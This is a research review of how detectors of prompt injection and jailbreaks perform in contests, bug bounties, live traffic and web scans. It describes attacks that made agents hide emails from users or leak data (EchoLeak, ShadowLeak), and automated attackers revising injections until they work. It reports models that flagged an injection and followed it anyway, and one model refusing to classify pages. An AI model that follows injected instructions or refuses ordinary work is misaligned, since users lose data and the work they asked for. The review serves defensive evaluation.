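The contest included three detectors: Prompt Shield, a commercial text classifier from Microsoft; TaskTracker, a linear probe based on how a model's activations change when it reads the emails; and a language-model judge. Participants also faced spotlighting, a preventive method that marks outside text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request, and a combination of all four defences.

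The first column of figures in the table gives the share of teams that beat each defence, out of those that tried, in the hardest setting of phase 1 with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model. The second gives the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success, across all settings. After the contest, the organisers measured recall on the emails that had made the assistant use its email tool (25,323 from phase 1 and 3,688 from phase 2) and false positives on 1,000 real emails from Enron.

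| Defence | Teams that beat it | Attempts before success | Recall, phase 1 | Recall, phase 2 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 | 60% | 43% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 90% | 4% |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5% |
| All combined | 17% | – | 99.8% | – | 10% |

The judge was the hardest single defence to beat, but part of its lead may come from a higher false-positive rate. The judge flagged 5% of the 1,000 Enron emails, while Prompt Shield flagged none. An office worker who receives 100 such emails a day would get five false alarms from the judge and ten from the combination, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for real use. Prompt Shield might have caught more attacks at a lower threshold, so a fair ranking would compare the detectors at the same false-positive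 rate.

TaskTracker's results depended on the model whose activations it read. The figures in the table are for Phi-3, a small open model from Microsoft. With two newer models from the same family, recall on the phase 1 attacks rose to 88% and 95%.

A third of the teams could still beat a judge with 99.4% recall because each team needed only one success. If a team wrote 500 emails that would all work on the assistant, and each had an independent 0.6% chance of getting past the judge, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 95%.

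The average numbers of attempts are only a rough guide to the work involved. They leave out teams that never succeeded, which makes the stronger defences look easier to beat than they were. Attempts also varied widely between teams. The judge's average of 506 has a standard deviation of 948, so a few very persistent teams probably account for much of that average.

Fewer than 1% of the attempts in phase 1 completed every step. The assistant used its email tool in response to 19% of the emails that a defence detected but only 4% of those that went undetected. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off between hiding an attack and making it work, which is plausible, but the gap may have other causes. Some participants sent harmless emails to see how the defences would react, and every email in the spotlighting settings counted as undetected because spotlighting does not detect anything.

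### What happened when the defenders responded

Before phase 2, the organisers updated all three detectors, added instructions to the assistant and blocked emails that resembled successful attacks from phase 1. No team then beat the full combination when it protected GPT-4o-mini, though at least three did when it protected Phi-3. The organisers made all these changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one helped. Phase 2 was also shorter and attracted about a quarter as many attempts.

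The attackers had also adapted, and the original Prompt Shield caught only 43% of the working attacks from phase 2, compared with 60% of those from phase 1. Many successful attack emails read like ordinary office messages, so a classifier that looks only at the text may be unable to tell them from legitimate ones.

Attacks by people can also reveal weaknesses that standard tests miss. The organisers later sent contest emails to Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection. Although nobody had revised the emails to attack SecAlign, 32% succeeded, compared with less than 5% of attacks in earlier benchmarks.

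The contest was not fully independent, because Microsoft supplied Prompt Shield and some of the organisers had developed TaskTracker. Still, Prompt Shield, Microsoft's commercial product, had the lowest recall of the three detectors, which suggests the test was not biased in the company's favour. The organisers cannot release Prompt Shield, but they published its classification of every submission, so other researchers can check the calculations.

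### A competition without detectors

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports a competition that covered more models but tested no detectors. The organisers asked some vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. The results therefore measure how many attacks a detector would need to stop, not how well any detector would stop them.

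The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with support from AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute. Participants had to make an AI agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, they had to get an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent messages. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

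Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results are more worrying when counted by scenario, as participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An operator protecting a single sensitive task may care more about whether anyone can find a working attack than about how many attempts fail.

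Even the success rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The second rate covers only attacks that participants thought might have worked, while the first also includes those they had given up on.

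The competition also produced evidence about which attacks belong in a test set. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the 2,679 had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A detector's average recall on such a collection would mostly reflect how well it catches attacks that stronger models already resist.

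### How prizes and volunteers shape the results

Competition rules influence where people put their effort. In LLMail-Inject, teams earned points for each combination of model, setting and defence that they beat. Those points fell by 15% for every team that beat the same combination, and the first few teams to beat it earned a bonus. The only team to beat a combination would get 0.85 points, while the first of ten teams would get 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. This encouraged teams to work on the strongest defences, which is a good way to find their weaknesses. But once a team had beaten a combination, it had no reason to look for a second method.

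Because some teams tried much harder than others, Abdelnabi and colleagues preferred to measure the share of teams that succeeded rather than the share of attempts that did. This measure is also biased, since weaker teams may not have tried the hardest combinations, but the ranking of the defences stayed similar when they counted only teams that had solved several combinations. Gray Swan dealt with a related problem by hiding the models' names so that participants could not single out a famous one.

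Neither contest could control who took part. In the Gray Swan competition, about 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity, so the success rates largely reflect what those 50 could do. One participant developed an attack template that, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The results might have been noticeably different if that person had not entered.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to cause. Real attackers would usually know less. But successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so a longer one would probably have produced successful attacks in more scenarios. Professional criminals might also be more skilled than the volunteers, or work for much longer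 than a $40,000 prize pool would justify.

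## Detectors and attacks observed in live use

Competitions attract determined attackers but have few ordinary users. A live service may have millions of them, so its operator can measure how often a detector would interrupt their use. The real attacks a detector misses are much harder to count, because operators rarely examine traffic that raised no alarm.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

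Some of the most detailed public figures from live traffic concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These detectors are meant to stop a model from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic worries most about a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on most questions in such a field, because someone making a weapon would need answers to many questions.

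Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the original design in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each topic, and software translates, paraphrases and disguises them to add variety. The developers then train two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's prompt. The other estimates after every token of the model's answer whether the full answer will be harmful, and can stop the answer partway.

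Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them were active. They knew the system's general design but could only send it queries. Over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), they submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impractical.

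A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations sampled from the site. It refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts in a fixed collection, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. But Sharma and colleagues evaluated this version only with automated tests, and the thousands of hours of human attacks in their paper were on a different system. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

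The human attackers found a fault that a test on stored prompts could have missed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

### The successor's month on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues later found attacks that got past separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Two of these attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker, reducing Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. But the difference between the two suggested that someone could find an attack that reduced accuracy less.

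The successor scores the prompt and answer together. In its final form, a linear probe scores every exchange, and a fine-tuned language model also scores those with high probe scores. The final score for these exchanges is an average weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the language model.

Anthropic ran this system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic, so the final system refused about a third less. They also compare the final system's rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests an almost eightfold improvement, but the 2025 figure came from a small sample and a system that covered only chemical weapons.

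The table compares this rebuilt older design with its three successors. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Model protected | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
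| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate designs. Its clearest advantage was that it needed only 3.5% of the computation of the older design.

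The 0.05% is a flag rate, not a false-positive rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. Precision could still be poor, because it can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate. If one exchange in 10,000 was an attack, precision would be at most 20% (0.01% / 0.05%), even if the system caught every attack.

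The average also hides differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. A chemistry teacher might therefore get far more refusals than the overall rate of one in 2,000 suggests.

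### What the attack tests add

A shadow deployment can't measure recall unless someone finds the attacks that the detector missed. Anthropic's evidence on missed attacks comes from paid testers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no attack that made the system answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

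This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the others. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Between tests, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. The systems protected different models too, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

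Dividing by the number of queries only partly corrects for unequal effort. One person might carefully plan 50 attacks, while another runs a script that sends 50,000 poor ones. The script would lower the vulnerability rate without making the system safer.

Anthropic built the classifiers, recruited most of the attackers and graded the results. Nobody in the paid program found one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all its questions past the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI also attacked various versions of the system.

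### Live prompts with artificial attacks

Researchers can also take only the harmless prompts from live traffic. Le and colleagues did this for the language-model judge that now screens prompts to public-service chatbots in Singapore. They picked 770 harmless prompts by hand from the chatbots' traffic and used software to generate 159 attacks and revise them against the chatbots.

The judge caught 87% of the attacks, and its published precision implies that it flagged about 4% of the harmless prompts. Protect AI's detector caught 40% of the attacks and, by the same calculation, flagged 17% of the harmless prompts. Prompt Guard caught 16% and flagged 5%. The harmless prompts deliberately included commands that resembled attacks, so all three detectors might raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use. The figures for Amazon's commercial guardrail imply that it flagged almost every harmless prompt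 but only 37% of the attacks. This is much worse than guessing and may reflect a mistake in the set-up.

The test shows realistically what might annoy users, but it contained no real attacks, so it can't measure how many the judge catches.

### Injections that a browser agent encountered

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test set built mostly from real attacks. Researchers at the AI search company Perplexity and two universities released it in October 2026. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are the same except that one contains a prompt injection. A browser agent in public use encountered 32,187 of the injections between September 2025 and September 2026, and the other 6,488 came from an earlier test set.

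To protect privacy, language models rewrote the pages around the injections, replacing real names, brands and addresses, but left the injections unchanged. Human reviewers checked about 10% of the rewritten pages.

The two pages in each BrowseSafe++ pair have the same topic and layout and differ only in the injection. A detector therefore cannot score well by recognising which collection a text came from, as it could on the fixed test sets described earlier.

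Each page comes in four forms that browser agents use: HTML source code, simplified text called Markdown, the outline that screen readers use, and a screenshot. The researchers tested 16 general models and detectors on 9,175 pairs. They trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on the other 29,500. The table shows results for BrowseSafe-Guard and seven of the general models. The recall figures follow from the published accuracy, F1 and false-positive rates.

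| Detector | HTML: recall | HTML: false-positive rate | Markdown: recall | Markdown: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 97% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 97% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 22.7% | 98% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 77% | 3.8% |
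| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 94% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 16% | 6.5% |

Most of the stronger models caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged between a seventh and a quarter of the clean pages. At GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate of 15.1% on Markdown, a browser agent that reads ten pages for one task would have about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent (1 − 0.849¹⁰).

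BrowseSafe-Guard raised far fewer false alarms and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 0.9% of clean Markdown pages and caught about 84% of the attacks. But its training pages came from the same source and rewriting process as the test pages, while the general models had only a written description of what to look for. Its lead may be smaller on pages from other sources.

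Detectors caught different attacks depending on which of three text forms of the page they read. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught at most 74% of attacks when it read only one form, but 88% when a flag on any of the three counted. Checking all three would also mean that a false alarm on any one form counted, and it would take three runs per page instead of one.

Claude Fable 5.1 often refused to classify the pages. On HTML it refused 42% of attacked pages and 18% of clean ones. Its false-positive rate was 6.5% on the pages it classified, but 23.6% if each refusal counted as an alarm. An operator would have to decide what the agent should do when the model refuses to classify a page.

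### Models that flag an injection and follow it anyway

The researchers also gave 15 of the models tools such as email and an ordinary task to do on each attacked page. In total, these models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74%), the same model had flagged the injection when asked to look for one in the detection test.

Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 16% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%. These rates depend on a broad definition of following, since the model that judged the results counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including an attempted tool call or a change of tone. The task instructions also required the models to finish everything without asking for confirmation.

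The models had flagged 74% of the attacks they followed, which shows that a model's ability to recognise an injection doesn't reliably protect it while it is doing something else. An operator should therefore test the agent's behaviour separately, even if the same model does well as a detector. The 74% doesn't show that models were especially likely to follow attacks they recognised, because the 15 models flagged a similar share of all attacked Markdown pages, nearly 80% on average.

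### From existing injections to revised ones

Most of the original injections failed to achieve their full aim. Chen and colleagues tried them on seven agents in 1,024 simulated tasks and used software to check whether the attacker's goal had been reached. The attacks succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent.

They then let an automated attacker revise each injection, with up to 64 attempts per task. After each failure, the attacker could see what the agent had done and which parts of the goal remained. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five agents. Someone who plants text on a website wouldn't normally have this information, but could practise on their own copy of a publicly available agent.

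Many attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer, so their success mattered less. When the attacker needed the agent to change something else, such as a file or a message, the success rate fell to 8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5 but stayed between 59% and 91% for the other models.

In another test, BrowseSafe-Guard screened the pages read by an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The attacker faced the same tasks with and without the detector.

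| Measure | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success with original injections | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but it gave little protection against attackers who could keep revising, because it less than doubled the work they had to do. It also made the agent fail on about 7% more of its ordinary tasks. An operator who expects attackers to plant one text and leave it might accept the extra failures, but stopping persistent attackers would require other protection as well.

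### When only flagged pages can enter the test

BrowseSafe++ contains real attacks, but not a random sample of them. A page could enter the collection only if the browser agent's existing classifier flagged it, or if it matched one of 25 text patterns and was included in a daily sample. The test therefore excludes any injection that the classifier missed and that matched none of the patterns.

Recall measured on such a collection applies only to attacks that resemble those already known. Suppose an agent encounters 1,000 injections, of which 800 use familiar wording and 200 do not. Existing tools flag only the familiar ones, so all the test cases come from those 800. A new detector that catches 95% of the familiar injections and 10% of the others would have 95% recall on the test but 78% on all 1,000.

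The contents of BrowseSafe++ are consistent with this bias. Chen and colleagues labelled 37,095 of the injections, or 96%, as explicit and only 398 as stealthy. Most real attacks may be explicit, or the tools may have found mainly the explicit ones, and the collection doesn't show which. The pattern matches help a little because they could add attacks that the classifier had missed, but only if those attacks used one of the listed phrases.

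A second filter may have made the test easier for some models. Three language models judged every candidate page from live browsing twice, and the researchers kept a page only if it received at least four of six votes as an injection. One of the three models was GPT-5.5, which the researchers later tested as a detector, so injections it failed to recognise were more likely to be removed before the test. Each clean page is a copy of an attacked page with the injection removed, so false-positive rates on these pages may differ from those in everyday browsing.

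In the selection process, the existing classifier flagged about 603,000 pages, and the patterns supplied the other half of the candidates. After the researchers removed duplicates, the vote confirmed only 58,036 pages from both sources together. Even if the classifier had found all of them, no more than about 11% of its flagged pages would have been confirmed injections. Its designers may have chosen a low threshold for flagging pages, and the vote could be wrong. Still, this is evidence from live use that most of a detector's alarms can be false, as the base-rate argument predicts.

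### How common injections are on the public web

A detector's precision depends on how often attacks appear in its input, and two groups have tried to measure how common they are on the web. Both used Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 as injections, using manual review and rules for groups of similar cases. The rest were harmless text such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 searched.

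If an agent read random pages from this archive, a detector with BrowseSafe-Guard's results on HTML would raise about 1,700 false alarms for each injection it caught. Real agents don't choose pages at random and might meet more injections on shopping or job sites than in the archive as a whole, so an operator would need to measure how often injections appear in their own traffic.

The one-in-124,000 figure is a lower limit for the archive. A phrase search misses new wording, most injections in other languages, and instructions that a site shows only to particular AI agents. The archive also contains few pages that require a login. The search has the same selection problem as BrowseSafe++, since it finds only injections that resemble ones the researchers already knew.

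Google scanned several snapshots for *AI threats in the wild* (2026). It searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and then used human review. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often educational material about the attack itself. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Changes in the size and content of the snapshots could also account for part of the increase.

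### What the injections were for

Many injections come from website owners who are trying to control how AI systems use their pages. Khodayari and colleagues sorted 15,387 confirmed injections by aim, and an injection could have more than one. They found some of the injections through two search engines for internet-connected devices.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system's output | 8,894 | 58% |
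| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Improve the reputation of a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Whether a detector should flag all of these depends on what the operator wants to prevent. A photographer's note telling AI systems not to copy the pictures has little in common with an attempt to steal a password, but both may be worded like an injection. A recall figure that combines these cases would mostly measure how well a detector finds disruptive or protective text. A detector could miss all 13 attempts at data theft and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of recall.

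Google also found mostly pranks, promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and advice to AI systems about summarising a page. It found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, which it considered unsophisticated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports a parallel search by the security company Forcepoint, which found instructions for agents with access to payments, including one with the details of a complete PayPal transaction. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought templates shared between websites suggested organised tools.

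Existing injections also seem to have little effect when nobody revises them. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page presented in four forms. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% for plain text, which removes signs that the instruction was hidden from human readers. It was lower for HTML, partly because some pages were too long for the models to process. These rates are similar to those for the original injections in BrowseSafe++, although the tasks and models differed.

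Injections can also stay online for a long time. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, two-thirds already contained an injection then. A detector that recognises old wording could therefore remain useful against many existing pages, even if it fails against new attacks.

### A deployed detector that missed an attack

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented case of a detector failing in a commercial product. Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. A stranger could send one email that later caused it to leak confidential information, without the user clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past several protections, including the classifier Microsoft used to detect prompt injections.

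The security company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft fixed the flaw and rated it critical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's vulnerability database. Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

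The case proves that an attacker could defeat this classifier and the protections around it in a real product. But one successful attack isn't enough to estimate the classifier's recall, because the classifier might have blocked thousands of other malicious emails or almost none.

ShadowLeak was a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the fix came in early August. The stolen data would have left from the provider's servers, so even good monitoring software on the user's computer might have recorded nothing.

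### Demonstrations, attempts and victims

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were researchers' demonstrations, and the reports on them identify no victims. Most of the injections in BrowseSafe++ and the web scans, by contrast, came from people who put them on real websites. They are evidence that people attempt such attacks, but not that anyone suffered a loss. To establish that an attack had a victim, an investigator would have to link the injection to evidence of harm, such as a fraudulent payment or a record of stolen files.

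A company's statement that no customers were affected also depends on what it could observe. If its detector missed an attack and its logs did not record the agent's actions, it might have no way to find a victim. Microsoft's statement is useful evidence against widespread known abuse of EchoLeak, but it cannot rule out an attack that left no recognisable trace.

Reports of successful detection have the opposite bias. Suppose an AI laboratory announces that it has closed 1,000 accounts that were working together to copy its model. The laboratory can count the accounts it found and the queries they sent, but not the accounts it missed. Its announcement would be the same whether there were 1,100 such accounts in total, for a recall of 91%, or 10,000, for a recall of 10%.

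Model extraction is especially hard to confirm because the training takes place on someone else's computers. Shared payment details or closely coordinated queries could be strong evidence that the accounts had the same owner, but weaker evidence of what the owner did with the answers, since a company might send millions of similar queries to test a product or label its own data. An outside reader would need to know how the laboratory ruled out such uses and how many of the suspended customers successfully appealed.

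## Why comparisons under real conditions are rare

Detectors can be evaluated on live traffic, as Anthropic and Perplexity have both done. Literature reviews show that such tests are rare, and surveys of researchers and practitioners suggest possible reasons.

### What literature reviews have counted

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues began with about 18,000 publications and found no evaluation in the wild. They also found no evidence that anyone had put the academic defences into use, and most of those defences were only prototypes. They warn that public sources may not reflect how well companies protect their systems or how often attackers target them. Their review was a fair description of published research up to December 2023, but it is out of date for language models because it predates the prompt-injection contests and live studies described earlier.

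In *The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences had results on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and only about 20% had results on the more demanding ImageNet. The newest of the five most-used attacks dated from 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and this count is a better guide than their claim in the introduction that researchers almost never test against one. But the count doesn't show how strong the attacks were, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests.

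Abad and colleagues also tested more than a dozen of the defences, including some that remove backdoors and some that detect them. On ImageNet, only one stopped the attacks and kept the model accurate. The others either let attacks through or ruined the model's accuracy, so success on small images did not reliably predict success on larger ones.

Reviews of tabular data and network traffic have concentrated on attacks, but they matter for detection too, because a detector's test is only as realistic as the attacks in it. *The Forgotten Domain* summarises a review of 53 papers on attacking models that use rows and columns of data, such as loan applications. Researchers had published code for only about a third of the attacks and often tried them on unprotected models. The reviewers checked each paper against eight practical criteria, such as whether the attack was fast enough and whether a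 person would believe the altered record. Most papers addressed two to six of them.

*Realistic Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) covers 98 publications on models that detect intrusions in network traffic. Many studies change a model's input numbers without checking whether a real network could produce them. For example, an altered record might list the shortest gap between two data packets as 26 seconds and the longest as 24 seconds. No real connection could produce that record, so a model's response to it reveals little about the model's security.

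Reviews of AI agents show that testing has grown quickly but is still narrow:

- *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) covers work relevant to agents that search the web and write reports. About 56% of the studies used simulated or offline data, and 32% used the real web. Fourteen evaluated defences, with almost no adaptive attacks.
- *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) covers 22 studies, of which seven report experiments on defences.
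- *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) concludes that evaluation "has matured rapidly" but still concentrates on attack success in test settings.

These reviews may include some of the same papers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

Testing has moved furthest toward real conditions for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which researchers have studied with adaptive attacks, public contests and some live traffic. It has moved partway for backdoors, because TrojAI tested detectors on hidden models, although the evaluators had planted the backdoors themselves. For adversarial images, data poisoning, model extraction and membership inference, published comparisons of detectors still come almost entirely from laboratories.

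### Recurring errors in laboratory tests

A laboratory test can be informative if the researchers avoid certain mistakes. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors. Most papers used machine learning for tasks such as finding malware, but a detector of attacks on AI needs much the same kind of test. Every paper had at least three errors. In 90% of them, at least some of the data did not represent the real problem. In 73%, the model benefited at least partly from information it would not have in real use, for example because the researchers chose its features using the test data.

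*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, using a new list of nine errors. Every paper had at least one, and the papers openly discussed only about 16% of their errors. Many of the papers concerned other uses of language models, such as finding bugs in code, so these figures do not apply specifically to detectors. They do show that passing review at a leading conference does not guarantee a realistic test.

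### Private traffic

Real prompts can contain medical questions, passwords and company documents, so an operator usually can't hand them to outside researchers. Arp and colleagues acknowledge that privacy and ethics sometimes rule out a live test. The companies that hold the traffic also write few of the papers. In the review by Martinez del Rincon and colleagues, large technology companies alone wrote only 5% of the academic papers, and companies of any kind were involved in about 26%.

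Researchers without real traffic often combine data from different sources, which can mislead them. Arp and colleagues showed this with DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps. It caught 96% of the malicious apps when those came from Chinese stores and the harmless ones came from Google's store, but only 85% when both kinds came from Google's store. One of the features most typical of harmless apps was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned to recognise where an app came from.

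Privacy is a weaker explanation for the lack of tests on indirect prompt injection, because many attackers put their instructions on public web pages. Perplexity released its collection after rewriting the pages around the injections. Direct prompts to a chatbot, and the query histories that reveal model extraction, often have no public equivalent.

### Closed commercial systems

Many commercial detectors are part of larger systems that outsiders can't see. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that involve large numbers of requests, and few events reach the last. The system combines evidence from several layers and does not respond immediately. If a tester sent 1,000 spam messages and Facebook suspended the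 account a day later, the tester would not know which message or which layer triggered the suspension.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers struggle to find real systems they can access or to build realistic copies. But some commercial detectors are much easier to test because they give a verdict on each text. Nasr and colleagues tested Google's Model Armor, Le and colleagues tested Amazon's guardrail, and Microsoft entered Prompt Shield in a public contest. A vendor's terms could also forbid comparing products or publishing results, but none of these studies measured how often that happens. The evidence that interfaces hinder testing is therefore stronger than the evidence that contracts do.

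Companies also have reasons to keep their defences secret. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) cites a review of model extraction that reported no known industry defences against several types of attack. Zhang points out that companies may have such defences without outsiders knowing.

### Few confirmed attacks to learn from

A realistic test needs realistic attacks, but there are few public records of confirmed attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the public AI Incident Database and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines cases that others had described as real-world attacks, mostly from a list kept by the nonprofit MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a real product or simulated a real situation without any malicious aim. Such cases show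 that an attack is possible, but not who would want to carry it out.

Victims may also fail to recognise attacks or decide not to report them. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that almost no company had published attacks on its deployed AI systems. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues also say that little is publicly known about real-world attacks and that some studies of attack methods may remain confidential.

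Practitioner surveys suggest that firms could miss attacks. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that in a study of 72 practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues, almost two-thirds rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the four common attack types they were asked about.

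In the talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Microsoft researcher Anderson (2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. This survey may be the study by Kumar and colleagues, whose figure of 25 out of 28 organisations is 89%, so the two figures should not count as separate evidence.

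All these surveys predate ChatGPT, and they cover awareness and skills more than what firms monitor or which attacks they have seen. They can't show how common attacks are, but they are a good reason not to assume that unreported attacks aren't happening.

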